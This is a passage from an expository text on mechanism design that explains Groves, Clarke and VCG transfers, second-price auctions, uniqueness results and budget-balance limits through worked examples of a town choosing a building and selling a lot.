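Groves transfers can reward lying if the planner doesn't choose the option with the highest total reported value. Suppose the town pays Groves transfers with h_i = 0 but chooses the building by majority. If everyone is honest, the library wins, and Cara gets 15 from it plus a transfer of 40 for its value to Ann and Ben, or 55 in total. If she claims to prefer the park, it wins, and she gets 10 + 50 = 60, so she gains by lying, even though the park happens to be the efficient choice. A planner who only approximates the maximum, perhaps because there are too many combinations of projects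 to compare, can lose the guarantee of honesty in the same way.

Groves transfers need private values. If the others' valuations depended on agent i's type, agent i could raise its transfer by misreporting what it knows. Suppose that only Cara has seen the survey showing that the lot floods, and that Ann would value a flood-prone park at only 20. The library is then the better choice, with a total value of 55 against 30 for the park. If Cara reports honestly, she gets 55, which is her value of 15 for the library plus a transfer of 40. If she reports that the lot stays dry, the planner credits Ann with a value of 50 for the park, builds it and pays Cara 50. Cara also values the park at 10, so she gets 60.

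Agent i's valuation must also not depend on what the others know. If it did, their false reports could mislead the planner about what the outcome is worth to agent i, even when agent i is honest. The planner would then be maximizing something other than agent i's utility.

Because utility is quasilinear, the others' values, paid to an agent in dollars, add one for one to the agent's own value. If Ben's willingness to pay for the library rose with every dollar he received, his utility would no longer be his value plus his transfer, and paying him the others' values would no longer make his utility equal the total value.

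### Charging for the difference an agent makes

With h_i = 0, the planner pays out 120 dollars to choose between two buildings, which few towns would want to do. The term h_i can bring this down without affecting anyone's incentives. Clarke's version sets

h_i(t_−i) = −max Σ_{j≠i} v_j(x0, t_j)

where the maximum is over all feasible outcomes x0. This is the largest total value that the others could have had if the planner had ignored agent i, with a minus sign in front. The *Clarke transfer* is then the value that the others get from the outcome the planner chose, minus the value that they would have got from the outcome best for them. It is zero or negative, so agents either pay or do nothing.

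Without Ann, the library would win by 45 to 10. With her, the town chooses the park, which is worth 10 to Ben and Cara together, so she pays 45 − 10 = 35. Without Ben, the park would still win by 60 to 25, and without Cara by 50 to 40. Neither changes the decision, so they pay nothing.

| | Value of the park | Transfer with h = 0 | Utility | Clarke transfer | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50 | 10 | 60 | −35 | 15 |
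| Ben | 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Cara | 10 | 50 | 60 | 0 | 10 |
| Sum | 60 | 120 | 180 | −35 | 25 |

The two sets of transfers differ by 45 for Ann, 60 for Ben and 50 for Cara, and no one's amount depends on their own report. The 35 dollars go to the planner.

Ben and Cara would each end up worse off by lying. If Ben reports 40 for the library, it wins, and he pays 35, the difference between the 60 that Ann and Cara would have had from the park and the 25 that they get from the library. He gains only 30 from the library, so he ends up with −5 instead of 0. If Cara reports 21 for the library, it wins by 61 to 60. The library is worth 15 to her and she pays 50 − 40 = 10, so she ends up with 5 instead of the 10 she would have had by telling the truth.

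Ann, the only one who pays, cannot lower her charge of 35 by understating her value as long as the park still wins, because the charge is computed entirely from Ben's and Cara's reports. If she reports 46 for the park, she still pays 35. If she reports 44, the library wins by 55 to 54, and she pays nothing, but her net benefit falls from 15 to 10.

Many lies make no difference to the liar. Ben could report anything up to 35 for the library without changing the decision or his own transfer, so these reports are exactly as good for him as the truth. But they can affect other people. If Ben reports 34, Ann's charge rises from 35 to 39.

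The principle is to charge people for what their choices cost everyone else, or to pay them for the benefit. *Incentive-based Decentralization*, an encyclopedia-style entry on these procedures, credits this formulation to Tideman and Tullock (1976). In a choice between two options, agents who change the decision are called *pivotal*, and more than one can be pivotal at once. Nath (2015), in *Mechanism Design with Monetary Transfers*, gives an example with two options, F and L:

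| | F | L |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 10 | 70 |
| Bob | 100 | 10 |
| Carol | 10 | 50 |
| Sum | 120 | 130 |

L wins, but it would lose without Alice or without Carol. Alice pays 110 − 60 = 50 and Carol pays 110 − 80 = 30. Alice gains 60 from having L instead of F and Carol gains 40, so each ends up 10 better off than if F had won, which is the margin by which L won. Ann's gain of 40 minus her payment of 35 likewise equals the park's margin of 5. This holds in general because a pivotal agent pays the others' loss, and the agent's gain minus that loss is the difference in surplus between the two options. An agent who tells the truth therefore never pays more for changing the decision than the change is worth to it.

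With Clarke transfers, an agent's utility is the surplus that everyone achieves together minus the surplus that the others could achieve without that agent. Nath calls this difference the agent's marginal contribution. For Ann it is 60 − 45 = 15.

### The second-price auction

Suppose the town sells the lot to one of the residents instead. Ann would pay up to 50 for it, Ben up to 30 and Cara up to 15. A resident who doesn't get the lot values the outcome at zero. The outcomes are the three possible owners, and the surplus of each outcome is the new owner's value, so the efficient choice is to give the lot to Ann.

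Without Ann, the lot would go to Ben, and the others' total value would be 30. With her, it is zero, so she pays 30. Ben pays nothing because the lot goes to Ann, and the others' total value is 50, whether or not he takes part. The same is true of Cara. The VCG mechanism with Clarke transfers is therefore a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

Vickrey argued directly that bidders in this auction do best to bid their full value. Bidding less can't lower the price, which somebody else's bid sets, and risks losing the lot at a price worth paying. Bidding more only adds cases in which the bidder wins at a price above what the lot is worth to them.

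He also considered charging the winner the third-highest bid. The winner still couldn't change the price, but honest bidding would no longer be best. If Ann bid 50 and Cara 15, Ben, who values the lot at 30, could bid 60, win and pay 15. Ann would lose a lot worth 50 to her, and Ben's payment would cover less than a third of that loss. An agent whose payment doesn't depend on its own bid still has reason to lie unless the payment also equals the loss its winning causes others.

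The auction works in reverse when the town is buying. Suppose two contractors could build the park at costs of 60 and 75 dollars. The cheaper one should get the job. Its presence saves the other contractor the 75 dollars it would otherwise have to spend on the work, so the Clarke transfer pays the cheaper contractor 75 dollars. In the list that Jackson and colleagues give, the agents who get paid are those whose presence makes others better off.

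To calculate the transfer, the planner has to compare the chosen outcome with those that would be available if the contractor were absent. If the planner merely ignored the contractor's costs, the other contractor would still do best if the first did the work, so the transfer would be zero and the first contractor would have to build the park without pay.

Because h_i can be any function of the others' reports, an auctioneer can also hand money back without weakening the incentive to bid truthfully. Mackenzie and Trudeau (2026), in *Endogenous shareholding auctions*, describe one such rule, the Bailey–Cavallo mechanism. With n bidders, the two highest each receive 1/n of the third-highest bid, and everyone else receives 1/n of the second-highest bid. In the sale of the lot, Ann still pays 30, but she and Ben each get back 5 and Cara gets 10. Each bidder's refund is a third of the second-highest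 bid *among the others*, so no one can increase their refund by bidding differently. Cara, who values the lot least, gets a larger refund than Ben, and Mackenzie and Trudeau point out that the second-highest bidder may envy the third.

### What Vickrey, Clarke and Groves each found

None of the three economists wrote down the whole theory. Vickrey's 1961 scheme for a state agency that trades a commodity pays sellers what is effectively a Clarke transfer. Each seller reports how much it would supply at each price. For each unit the seller delivers, the agency pays the price that would have prevailed if the seller had stopped at that unit.

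For example, suppose buyers will take Q units in total at a price of 20 − Q dollars. Other sellers always bring four units, and one large seller can produce up to six more at 8 dollars each. If it produces all six, the market price is 10 dollars and its profit is 6 × 2 = 12. If it claims that it can supply only four, the price rises to 12 and its profit to 4 × 4 = 16, so it does better by holding back when every unit sells at the market price. Under Vickrey's rule, it would get 15 dollars for its first unit, 14 for its second, and so on down to 10 for its sixth, which adds up to 75 dollars and a profit of 27. If it stopped at four units, it would get 54 dollars and a profit of 22. The rule pays the seller what each unit is worth to the buyers, so the seller wants to deliver every unit that is worth more to them than it costs to produce.

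Ten years later, Clarke applied this to goods that everyone shares. Society first assigns each person a price per unit, and these prices together cover the cost of a unit. Each person then reports how much they would pay for each additional unit. Their *fixed charge* is their assigned price times the quantity the group would choose if the person valued every unit at that price. They also pay a *variable charge* for the difference between that quantity and the one the group actually chooses. For each unit of the difference, this charge is the cost of the unit minus what everyone else said they would pay for it. If the actual quantity is smaller, the variable charge is a rebate.

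Two neighbours, Dan and Eva, can hire a band at 10 dollars an hour. After q hours, Dan would pay 12 − q dollars an hour for more music and Eva would pay 8 − q. They should hire the band for five hours, when their rates, 7 and 3, add up to 10. Each has an assigned price of 5 dollars an hour. Dan's variable charge is the band's hourly price minus Eva's rate, or 10 − (8 − q) = 2 + q dollars an hour. It reaches 5 at three hours, so his fixed charge is 3 × 5 = 15 dollars. Extending the music from three hours to five costs him another 12 dollars.

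If Dan understated his demand so that the band played for only four hours, he would save 6.50 dollars and lose music worth 7.50 to him. The fixed charge doesn't affect this comparison because it depends only on his assigned price and Eva's report, so it forms part of h_i in the notation of Groves transfers. Clarke's original baseline differs slightly from the modern one. It is what the group would do if Dan valued every hour at his assigned price, whereas the modern formula leaves him out altogether.

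In the company Groves studied, each division keeps its own profit. The head also pays each division's manager the profit the head expects all the other divisions to make, given everyone's messages, minus a constant. Groves suggested thinking of the constant as the price of a franchise. When the head allocates a scarce resource, the payment can also be seen as a charge for the amount a division receives. The price per unit generally varies across divisions, and in the version of his model with identical divisions, it falls as a division receives more.

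A company could also align its managers by giving each a share of total profit. Groves compared this with his own rule. Under profit-sharing, a manager who makes poor decisions lowers everyone's pay. Under Groves's rule, a division's pay depends on the messages the other managers send but not on how well they then run their divisions. The head doesn't need to know whether the messages are accurate. Groves's proof requires the divisions' circumstances to be statistically independent, because otherwise a manager might learn something about another division from the head's reply that the head had not been able to work out.

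The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the background paper for that year's Nobel prize in economics, credits Clarke and Groves with showing that a class of mechanisms makes honesty a dominant strategy and leads to the efficient level of a public good when utility is quasilinear. *Letter Concerning Originality in Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), posted on a blog under Clarke's name, complained that the committee had repeated a common mistake about who originated the idea. Clarke's and Groves's own papers do support a less even division of credit than the committee's sentence suggests. Clarke's paper deals with a public good and argues that honesty is best whatever the others report. Groves's paper introduces the free constant that extends a single rule to a family of rules, but it concerns managers, and its theorem assumes that the other managers behave as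 prescribed. Groves turned to public inputs in 1975, in work with Martin Loeb.

Vickrey's auction also had forerunners, but he did not know of them and presented the second-price rule as new. Lucking-Reiley (2000), in *Vickrey Auctions in Practice*, traced it back to nineteenth-century sales of postage stamps.

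## Why no other transfers will do

Groves transfers leave the planner free to choose only the term h_i. If the set of possible types has no gaps and a few technical conditions hold, every mechanism that is efficient and makes truth-telling a dominant strategy pays Groves transfers. So if the Clarke transfer charges Ann 35 dollars for getting the park instead of the library, no such mechanism can charge her only 30.

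### One buyer and one price

Suppose an item costs 5 dollars to supply and one agent may want it. Efficiency requires supplying it if the agent values it at more than 5 dollars and withholding it if the agent values it at less. To fit this into the definition, count the supplier as a second agent with a known valuation of −5 for supplying the item. The buyer's Groves transfer is then −5 + h with the item and h without it, so the buyer pays exactly 5 dollars more with the item than without it.

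Any truthful mechanism for this decision must charge a single price for the item. If two reports both won the buyer the item but at different prices, the buyer would always submit the one with the lower price.

Suppose the item costs 5 and its value to the buyer can be anything from 0 to 10. At a price of 7, a buyer who values it at 6 would claim a low value and go without, although the item is worth more than it costs. At a price of 3, a buyer who values it at 4 would claim a high value and get an item that is worth less than it costs. Every price other than 5 leaves some values between the price and the cost, and a buyer with one of those values gains by lying. The planner can still add a flat fee, the h term, for example by charging 1 dollar without the item and 6 with it.

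Now suppose the value can only be 0 or 10. Any price from 0 to 10 then gives the efficient outcome. At a price of 8, the buyer takes the item if its value is 10 and declines it if its value is 0, yet 8 is not a Groves price. If the value could lie between 0 and 3 or between 8 and 10, any price from 3 to 8 would work.

### How the proof goes

Fix the other agents' reports and leave them out of the notation. Let U(t_i) be the utility that agent i gets by truthfully reporting type t_i. If it reported r_i instead, it would get the same outcome and transfer as an agent whose type really was r_i. Its utility would differ from U(r_i) only because the two types value that outcome differently. Truth-telling must be at least as good as this lie, and the same must hold for an agent of type r_i who considers reporting t_i. Together, the two conditions give

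v_i(f0(r_i), t_i) − v_i(f0(r_i), r_i) ≤ U(t_i) − U(r_i) ≤ v_i(f0(t_i), t_i) − v_i(f0(t_i), r_i)

Neither bound depends on the transfers. As the two types move closer together, the bounds normally converge to the same rate, which is how fast the agent's valuation of the chosen outcome changes with its type. The agent's utility must therefore change at that rate too, whatever the transfers are. If small steps through possible types connect any two types, these changes add up to the difference in utility between them.

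If two transfer rules both keep agents truthful under the same outcome function, agent i's transfers under them can therefore differ only by an amount that doesn't depend on i's type, though it may depend on the others' reports. Groves transfers are one such rule, and adding such an amount to them only changes h_i, so every other such rule is also a Groves transfer.

In the example with values of 0 and 10, the bounds let the high type's utility exceed the low type's by anything from 0 to 10. If all the values in between are possible, utility stays flat up to 5 and then rises dollar for dollar with value. The high type must then end up exactly 5 better off than the low type, which fixes the price at 5.

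Brown University's *Uniqueness of the VCG Mechanism* (2020) looks at the transfers directly, which is also possible when the number of outcomes is finite. Suppose Ann and Cara report truthfully and prefer the park by 35 dollars in total. The efficient choice then switches to the library when Ben prefers it by 35. If the town charged him 33 for the switch, he would exaggerate when he preferred the library by 34. If it charged 37, he would understate his value when he preferred the library by 36. The charge therefore has to be 35. With more than two outcomes, the same reasoning fixes the difference in transfer between any two neighbouring outcomes, which are outcomes that nearly identical types can bring about. If the type set has no gaps, a chain of neighbours links every pair of outcomes, so the difference is fixed for every pair.

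### How rich the set of types must be

Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved uniqueness in 1977 for agents who can have any valuations, and for a narrower set containing continuous valuations. Mark Walker proved it a year later for concave valuations, where each additional unit is worth no more than the last. Yoon (2020) recounts this history in *The uniqueness of dynamic Groves mechanisms on restricted domains* and extends the result to decisions that recur over many periods while agents' types change.

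Holmstrom (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, covered both earlier results with a single condition, that the set of valuations be "smoothly connected". Convex sets, which contain every mixture of any two of their members, meet this condition. He also gave an example where the condition does not hold and uniqueness fails.

Having no gaps is not enough when the number of outcomes is infinite. Suppose a town can place a bus stop anywhere along a ten-block street for one resident, who loses a dollar for every block of walking. Only the resident knows where on the street they live. The efficient choice is to put the stop at their door, and since there are no other agents, a Groves transfer is a fixed sum. But the town could also pay the resident 50 cents for every block between the street's western end and the stop. Claiming to live one block further east would earn 50 cents and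 cost a dollar in walking, so the resident would still tell the truth.

The payment works because the resident's valuation peaks sharply exactly where the town puts the stop. A resident loses a dollar per block by misreporting in either direction, so the bounds in the proof never meet. If the town could only use the eleven street corners, it would lose this freedom to vary the payment. A resident who lives almost midway between two corners barely cares which one gets the stop, so any difference in payment would tempt them to lie.

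Carbajal (2010), in *On the uniqueness of Groves mechanisms and the payoff equivalence principle*, found a weaker condition than Holmstrom's that is necessary and sufficient, given some regularity assumptions. As Yoon states it, at any type where the maximum surplus changes smoothly, the rate at which the agent's valuation of the chosen outcome changes must not drop as the type passes through that point. In the bus stop example, it drops from +1 to −1 dollar per block. An increase in the rate does not violate the condition.

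### Raising money from gaps

Real type sets can have gaps, for instance when bids must be whole dollars. Brown University shows that the auctioneer can then charge the winner the second-highest bid plus any fraction of a dollar, such as 50 cents, without giving bidders a reason to lie, provided that a winner who tied for first pays only their own bid.

In *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design with General Type Spaces*, Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm (2025) work out how much a seller can collect by using such gaps while keeping the allocation efficient and bidders truthful, and charging nobody more than their outcome is worth to them.

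Some extra revenue is available even without gaps. Suppose the town is selling the lot and knows that Ann values it at 40 or more. The Clarke transfer charges her 30 by comparing the outcome with what would happen without her. The town could instead compare it with what would happen if she had the lowest value she could have, and charge her 40. This is still a Groves transfer, since the 40 doesn't depend on her report. Vijay Krishna and Motty Perry introduced this *weakest-type mechanism*. If the type sets have no gaps, no other efficient mechanism that meets the conditions collects more from anyone.

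Prasad and colleagues show that the weakest-type mechanism can raise less revenue than possible when there are gaps between a bidder's possible types. In their example, a seller has two items, A and B. The first bidder wants only one of them and values it at 4 dollars or more, but the seller doesn't know which one. A second bidder would pay 3 for B and a third would pay 1 for A. The efficient allocation always gives the first bidder the item she wants. If that is A, she pays 1 with Clarke transfers and 2 under the weakest-type mechanism. But the seller could charge her 4 for whichever item she wants.

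No Groves transfer does this. If she takes B, the others lose 3 in value, and if she takes A, they lose 1, so Groves transfers must charge her 2 more for B than for A. The seller can ignore that difference because no possible bidder is close to indifferent between the two items.

In general, an agent's possible types can be divided into connected pieces. The uniqueness theorem still holds within each piece, so the transfers are fixed up to one constant per piece. The constants must be low enough that nobody pays more than their outcome is worth and no type gains by claiming to belong to a different piece. One set of constants makes every payment as high as these limits allow, and it can be found by computing shortest paths through a network whose points are the pieces and whose distances are the limits.

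The seller can earn more if it knows more about the bidder. Suppose it can no longer rule out that the first bidder values A at 4 and B at 5. This bidder should still get A, since 4 + 3 is more than 5 + 1. But if each item cost 4, she would gain 1 from B and nothing from A, so she would ask for B. The seller therefore has to lower the price of A to 3.

These prices are also efficient only if the planner is right about which values are possible. In the example of the item that costs 5, a price of 8 is efficient only if nobody values the item at between 5 and 8. Anyone who does will go without it, even though they value it at more than it costs. A price of 5 is efficient even if the planner is wrong about the possible values.

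### Unequal weights and other goals

So far the outcome function has been efficient. A planner with other goals might hope that different transfers could make people truthful under a different rule. In 1979, Kevin Roberts proved that there are few such rules when there are at least three outcomes (but finitely many) and agents can have any valuations. If each outcome is chosen at some profile and truth-telling is a dominant strategy for suitable transfers, then f0(t) must maximize

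Σ λ_i v_i(x0, t_i) + c(x0)

The weights λ_i are fixed numbers, none negative and at least one positive. The constant c(x0) depends only on the outcome. Economists call such a rule an *affine maximizer*, and Lavi, Mu'Alem and Nisan, in *Two simplified proofs for Roberts' theorem*, call it weighted VCG. The rule is efficient when all the weights are equal and all the constants are zero. A dictatorship gives all the weight to one agent. The constants can represent effects on people who submit no reports. If the library were worth 8 dollars to schoolchildren from outside the town, the planner could add 8 to its total, and the library would beat the park by 63 to 60.

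The transfers are a weighted version of Groves's. In Nehama (2019), *Almost Quasi-linear Utilities in Disguise*, the formula, written here with money received as positive, is

x_i(t) = (1/λ_i) [Σ_{j≠i} λ_j v_j(f0(t), t_j) + c(f0(t))] + h_i(t_−i)

for agents with a positive weight. Agent i's utility is then the planner's weighted total divided by λ_i, plus h_i, so what is best for the agent is again what is best by the planner's standard. An agent with zero weight gets a transfer that doesn't depend on its own report.

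If Ben again has a weight of 2, the library wins by 85 to 60. Ann and Cara together prefer the park by 35 dollars, and Ben's value counts double, so he changes the decision if he prefers the library by more than 17.50 dollars. In the version without extra fees, he pays 17.50 dollars, which is half the loss he causes the others. He gains 30 dollars from the library, so he ends up 12.50 dollars ahead.

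A planner can therefore weight people unequally, as long as it sets the weights before seeing the reports. It can give Ben extra weight because it already knows that he is poor, but it can't let anyone's weight depend on how much they say they would pay.

With only two outcomes, the planner has far more freedom. Carbajal, McLennan and Tourky (2012), in *Truthful Implementation and Preference Aggregation in Restricted Domains*, show that a rule works if each agent faces a cutoff that depends only on the others' reports, and the rule chooses one outcome when the agent's preference for it exceeds the cutoff and the other when it falls short. For example, a town worried about rich residents could count at most 20 dollars of anyone's preference between the park and the library. Ann's 40 for the park and Ben's 30 for the library would then each count as 20. Cara adds 5 for the library, so it wins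 by 25 to 20. Ben would pay 15, because given the other two reports, the library wins only if he prefers it by more than 15.

The cap breaks down when the pool becomes a third option. Suppose that the residents' values are

| | Library | Pool | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Ben | 18 | 9 | 0 |
| Cara | 18 | 9 | 0 |

With the cap, the pool beats the library by 20 to 18, and the park beats the pool by the same margin. But the library beats the park by 36 to 20, since half of Ann's preference for the park no longer counts. Each option loses to another, so the comparisons can't determine a best one.

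Mishra and Sen (2010), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, assume that the planner treats the options alike, with no constants favouring any of them. They prove that any rule under which truth-telling can be dominant must then rank the options consistently, and that with three or more options, only a weighted sum provides a ranking with the properties this requires. If the planner also treats the agents alike, the weights must be equal and only the efficient rule remains, apart from how it breaks ties. A planner with no strong views about welfare weights therefore has a reason to use the unweighted sum.

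Roberts's theorem has needed one correction. A rule that always picks the first agent's favourite, and breaks ties by picking what the second agent likes least, is an affine maximizer with all the weight on the first agent, but it gives the second agent a reason to lie. Carbajal and colleagues therefore require ties to be broken in a way that keeps agents with zero weight truthful too.

The theorem also relies on agents having a wide range of possible valuations. If every value lies between 0 and 1, some workable rules are not affine maximizers. Mishra and Sen describe one for two agents that picks outcome c whenever the first agent prefers c to b and the second prefers b to c, each by at least half a unit, even if the second agent's preference is stronger. Their theorem still holds when values are limited this way, because it applies only to planners who treat the options alike.

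The range of types is narrower still in markets for private goods. A buyer of housing or health care may care only about getting one unit, so a single number describes their type. This is why the planner in Dworczak's model could charge more than the cost, in effect giving less weight to people with a high willingness to pay, without tempting anyone to lie.

### Truthful on average

A planner might settle for a *Bayesian incentive compatible* mechanism, in which being truthful gives each agent its best average outcome, based on its beliefs about the others and provided that they are truthful too. The revelation principle also applies to these mechanisms, so the ordinary sealed-bid auction has an equivalent of this kind.

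This gives the planner more freedom over individual payments but not over what each type can expect. Suppose two bidders have values that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 dollars. In the ordinary auction, a bidder with a value of 80 bids 40 and wins with probability 0.8, so the expected payment is 32. In a second-price auction, the same bidder also wins with probability 0.8 and pays the rival's value, which averages 40 when it is below 80, so the expected payment is again 32. But if the rival's value is 10, the bidder pays 40 in the ordinary auction and 10 in the second-price auction.

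Williams (1999), in *A characterization of efficient, Bayesian incentive compatible mechanisms*, proved that once agents know their own types, any efficient mechanism that is truthful on average gives each of them the same expected payoff as some VCG mechanism. Krishna and Perry proved a similar result, and both results rest on assumptions about the set of types. The reasoning is the same as before, except that it uses expected utility and assumes that types are statistically independent. If Ben could infer something about Ann's value from his own, his expected transfer could change with his type even if his report stayed the same, and the transfers would no longer drop out of the bounds.

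This equivalence does not hold for every outcome function. According to *Wherefore BIC = DIC?* (2026), it is guaranteed for all outcome functions only if a single number can describe each type and the value of every outcome changes linearly with that number. Otherwise, even with two agents, some mechanisms that are truthful on average have no dominant-strategy counterpart with the same payoffs.

For efficient rules, though, Williams points out that a planner who wants a further property that depends only on expected payoffs can limit the search to VCG mechanisms. If every VCG mechanism leaves either some type expecting to lose by taking part or the planner expecting a deficit, so does every other efficient mechanism that is truthful on average.

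## Paying for it: balanced budgets and voluntary participation

A planner who wants an efficient choice and honest reports in dominant strategies must use Groves transfers, at least when the agents' possible types have no gaps. The planner can then choose only the term h_i, and may need it to meet practical requirements other than honesty.

A planner without money needs transfers that sum to zero or less, which economists call *no deficit*. If no money should leave the group either, the transfers must sum to exactly zero, which is *budget balance*. If people are free to stay away, the mechanism must leave each of them at least as well off as staying away would, which is called *participation*, or individual rationality.

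### When transfers can sum to zero

Write S*(t) for the largest surplus available at the type profile t. Under Groves transfers, each agent's valuation of the chosen outcome appears in the transfers of the other n − 1 agents, so the transfers sum to

(n − 1) S*(t) + Σ h_i(t_−i)

To balance the budget, the h_i terms must cancel the first part at every profile. Since h_i cannot depend on agent i's type, this is possible only if S* is a sum of n terms, each of which leaves out a different agent's type. If it is, the planner can balance the budget by setting h_i to −(n − 1) times the term that leaves out agent i's type.

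Suppose two people want one item, and each may value it at anything from 0 to 1. S* is then the larger of the two values. If S* were the sum of two terms, each depending on only one person's value, the surplus at (1, 1) plus the surplus at (0, 0) would equal the surplus at (1, 0) plus the surplus at (0, 1), because both sums would contain the same four numbers. But the first sum is 1 + 0 and the second is 1 + 1, so no efficient mechanism in which truth-telling is a dominant strategy can balance the budget for every pair of values.

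A similar check works for more bidders. It compares the total surplus over profiles of zeros and ones that have an even number of ones with the total over those that have an odd number. Switching one bidder's value between 0 and 1 moves a profile from one group to the other, but doesn't change a term that leaves out that bidder, so the term adds the same amount to both totals. With three bidders, the totals are 3 and 4, so the surplus can't be a sum of such terms.

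The values between 0 and 1 matter even though the check doesn't use them. If 0 and 1 were the only possible values, the planner could give the item to someone who values it at 1 without using money, since a person with a value of 0 would gain nothing by claiming it.

Some decisions pass the test. Suppose three people share an office, and each person's loss in dollars is the square of the gap between the actual temperature and the one they prefer. The efficient temperature is the average of the three preferences. The total loss is then a third of the sum of the squared differences between each pair's preferences, so each term leaves out one person. If they prefer 17, 20 and 23 degrees, the planner sets the thermostat at 20, and under balanced Groves transfers the first and third people each pay the second 3 dollars. With only two people, the decision fails the test because the only pair includes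 everyone.

The test is also easy to pass if the planner already knows one agent's valuations. That agent has nothing to report, so it can receive whatever the others pay or cover whatever they are owed without affecting anyone's incentives.

### Charges that never run a deficit

Clarke transfers meet the weaker condition. They charge each agent the others' combined loss from not getting the outcome that is best for them as a group. This loss can't be negative, so no transfer is positive and the planner never has to add money. This reasoning requires every outcome to remain feasible without the agent, so it doesn't cover the contractor who builds the park.

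Clarke transfers also satisfy participation if no valuation is negative and an agent who stays away gets zero utility. Let y0 be the outcome that maximizes the total value of everyone except agent i. The planner could have chosen y0, so the largest surplus is at least the others' total value for y0 plus agent i's value for it. Agent i's utility is the largest surplus minus the others' total value for y0, so it is at least v_i(y0, t_i), which is not negative.

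This guarantee fails when valuations can be negative. If two agents split the cost of the public project equally, and their valuations after paying their shares are −5 and 35 dollars, the project goes ahead. The first agent doesn't change the decision, so it gets no transfer and loses 5 dollars. The second agent pays 5 dollars because it changes the decision.

If the planner refunds those 5 dollars to the first agent, it must also give that agent 5 dollars when both agents have a valuation of 35, because the refund can depend only on the second agent's report. By the same reasoning, the second agent must get 5 dollars in that case. With those valuations neither agent is pivotal, so the planner collects nothing but owes 10 dollars.

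Clarke transfers can also exceed the gain from making the efficient choice. If the 35 dollars Ann pays for the park leave the town, the residents are left with a total value of 25 dollars. They would have had 55 if the town had built the library without asking anyone.

### Handing the money back

Every Groves mechanism consists of Clarke transfers plus a refund to each agent that depends only on the others' reports. Guo, Markakis and colleagues look for refunds that return as much money as possible to the agents without ever causing a deficit in *Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (2012).

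The Bailey–Cavallo mechanism works for any decision, not just the auctions described earlier. For each agent, the planner holds the other agents' reports fixed, finds the smallest total it could have collected over all of that agent's possible reports, and refunds the agent 1/n of this amount. The agent can't influence its refund, because the refund depends only on the others' reports. Each of these minimums is at most the planner's actual revenue, so the n refunds never add up to more than the planner has collected.

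In a single-item auction with n bidders, the planner is left with 2/n of the gap between the second- and third-highest bids. In the sale of the lot, the planner is left with 10 of the 30 dollars Ann pays. If seven more people had bid, all lower than the existing bidders, the planner would have been left with 3 dollars.

Guo and colleagues call a mechanism *individually undominated* if no other Groves mechanism without a deficit is at least as good for every agent at every profile, and better for some agent at some profile. They prove that this holds exactly when each refund is as large as it can be, given the others' refunds. An agent's refund must therefore equal the least money that would remain after everyone else's refunds, across all the reports the agent could have made. The Bailey–Cavallo auction meets this condition because a bidder could always have matched the second-highest of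 the other bids, in which case the refunds would have used up the revenue exactly.

A mechanism that is undominated in this sense may not be the best one for the group. In one of their examples with five bidders, an individually undominated rule returns 1.50 dollars when the bids are 3, 2, 2, 2 and 2, while Bailey–Cavallo returns all 2 dollars. But when the third-highest bid is zero, Bailey–Cavallo returns only (n − 2)/n of the revenue, which is half with four bidders. In 2009, Mingyu Guo and Vincent Conitzer designed a rule that returns the largest possible share in the worst case, and Hervé Moulin independently found the same rule for bidders who each want one unit.

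These refunds don't help when the town chooses between the park and the library. Whatever Ben and Cara report, Ann could have claimed such a strong preference for the building their combined reports favor that nobody would have been pivotal. Ben and Cara could each have done the same, so the smallest possible revenue is always zero, and so are the refunds. Moulin proved in 1986 that when a group chooses among finitely many options that cost nothing, any Groves mechanism that never runs a deficit and gives the agents a higher total than Clarke transfers at some profile gives them a lower total at another. According to Guo and colleagues, the same holds for a public project if everyone pays an equal share of the cost, but if the shares differ, some other mechanism does better than Clarke's.

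### Paying the expected effect on others

The budget can balance exactly if the planner settles for reports that are truthful on average. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet published a mechanism that does this in 1979, as did Kenneth Arrow. Groves transfers pay an agent the others' actual value for the outcome. Here the agent gets the *expected* value instead. Let

E_i(t_i) = the expected sum of the others' valuations of f0(t), when agent i reports t_i and the others are truthful

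where the average is over the others' types. The *expected-externality* transfer is

x_i(t) = E_i(t_i) − (1/(n − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} E_j(t_j)

Agent i receives E_i, and each of the other n − 1 agents pays 1/(n − 1) of it, so the transfers always sum to zero. In agent i's transfer, only E_i depends on i's own report. If the others are truthful, agent i's expected valuation plus E_i is the expected surplus, which is highest when i is truthful too.

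Suppose two bidders' values for an item are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 dollars. Under the formula, the winner pays the loser (w² − l²)/200, where w is the higher report and l is the lower. With values of 80 and 60, the loser receives 14 dollars.

If the loser had known the winner's value, though, it would have lied. By reporting 100, it would have won an item worth 60 to it and paid 18, for a gain of 42. On average the lie reduces the bidder's gain, because it would make the same large payment against weak rivals whom it could have beaten honestly. Truth-telling is therefore best only for a bidder who has the right beliefs about its rival and expects the rival to be truthful. The planner needs the same beliefs to calculate the transfers. As in Groves's theorem, the types must also be statistically independent.

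### A buyer and a seller

The expected-externality mechanism ignores participation, and adding it can make balance impossible. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this for a seller who owns an item and a buyer who may want it. Suppose the seller's cost of giving it up and the buyer's value are independent, that each can fall anywhere in some interval, and that the intervals overlap. Then no mechanism can do all of the following:

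- trade exactly when the buyer's value is higher than the seller's cost
- make truth-telling best on average
- leave every type of buyer and seller expecting no loss
- avoid an expected deficit

Suppose the buyer's value v and the seller's cost c are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 dollar. Trade is worthwhile half the time and then creates an average gain of 1/3 of a dollar, so the expected gain is 1/6. In the VCG mechanism, if they trade, the buyer pays the seller's cost and the seller receives the buyer's value. Each gains v − c, so together they gain twice what the trade creates, and the planner has to supply the extra v − c. Its expected subsidy is therefore also 1/6 of a dollar.

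Other transfers cannot lower this amount. By Williams's equivalence result, the planner can only change each trader's expected payment by a fixed sum, even if honesty only has to be the trader's best choice on average. A buyer with a value of 0 and a seller with a cost of 1 already expect to gain nothing, so they would refuse to participate if the planner charged their side more.

### Giving up some trades

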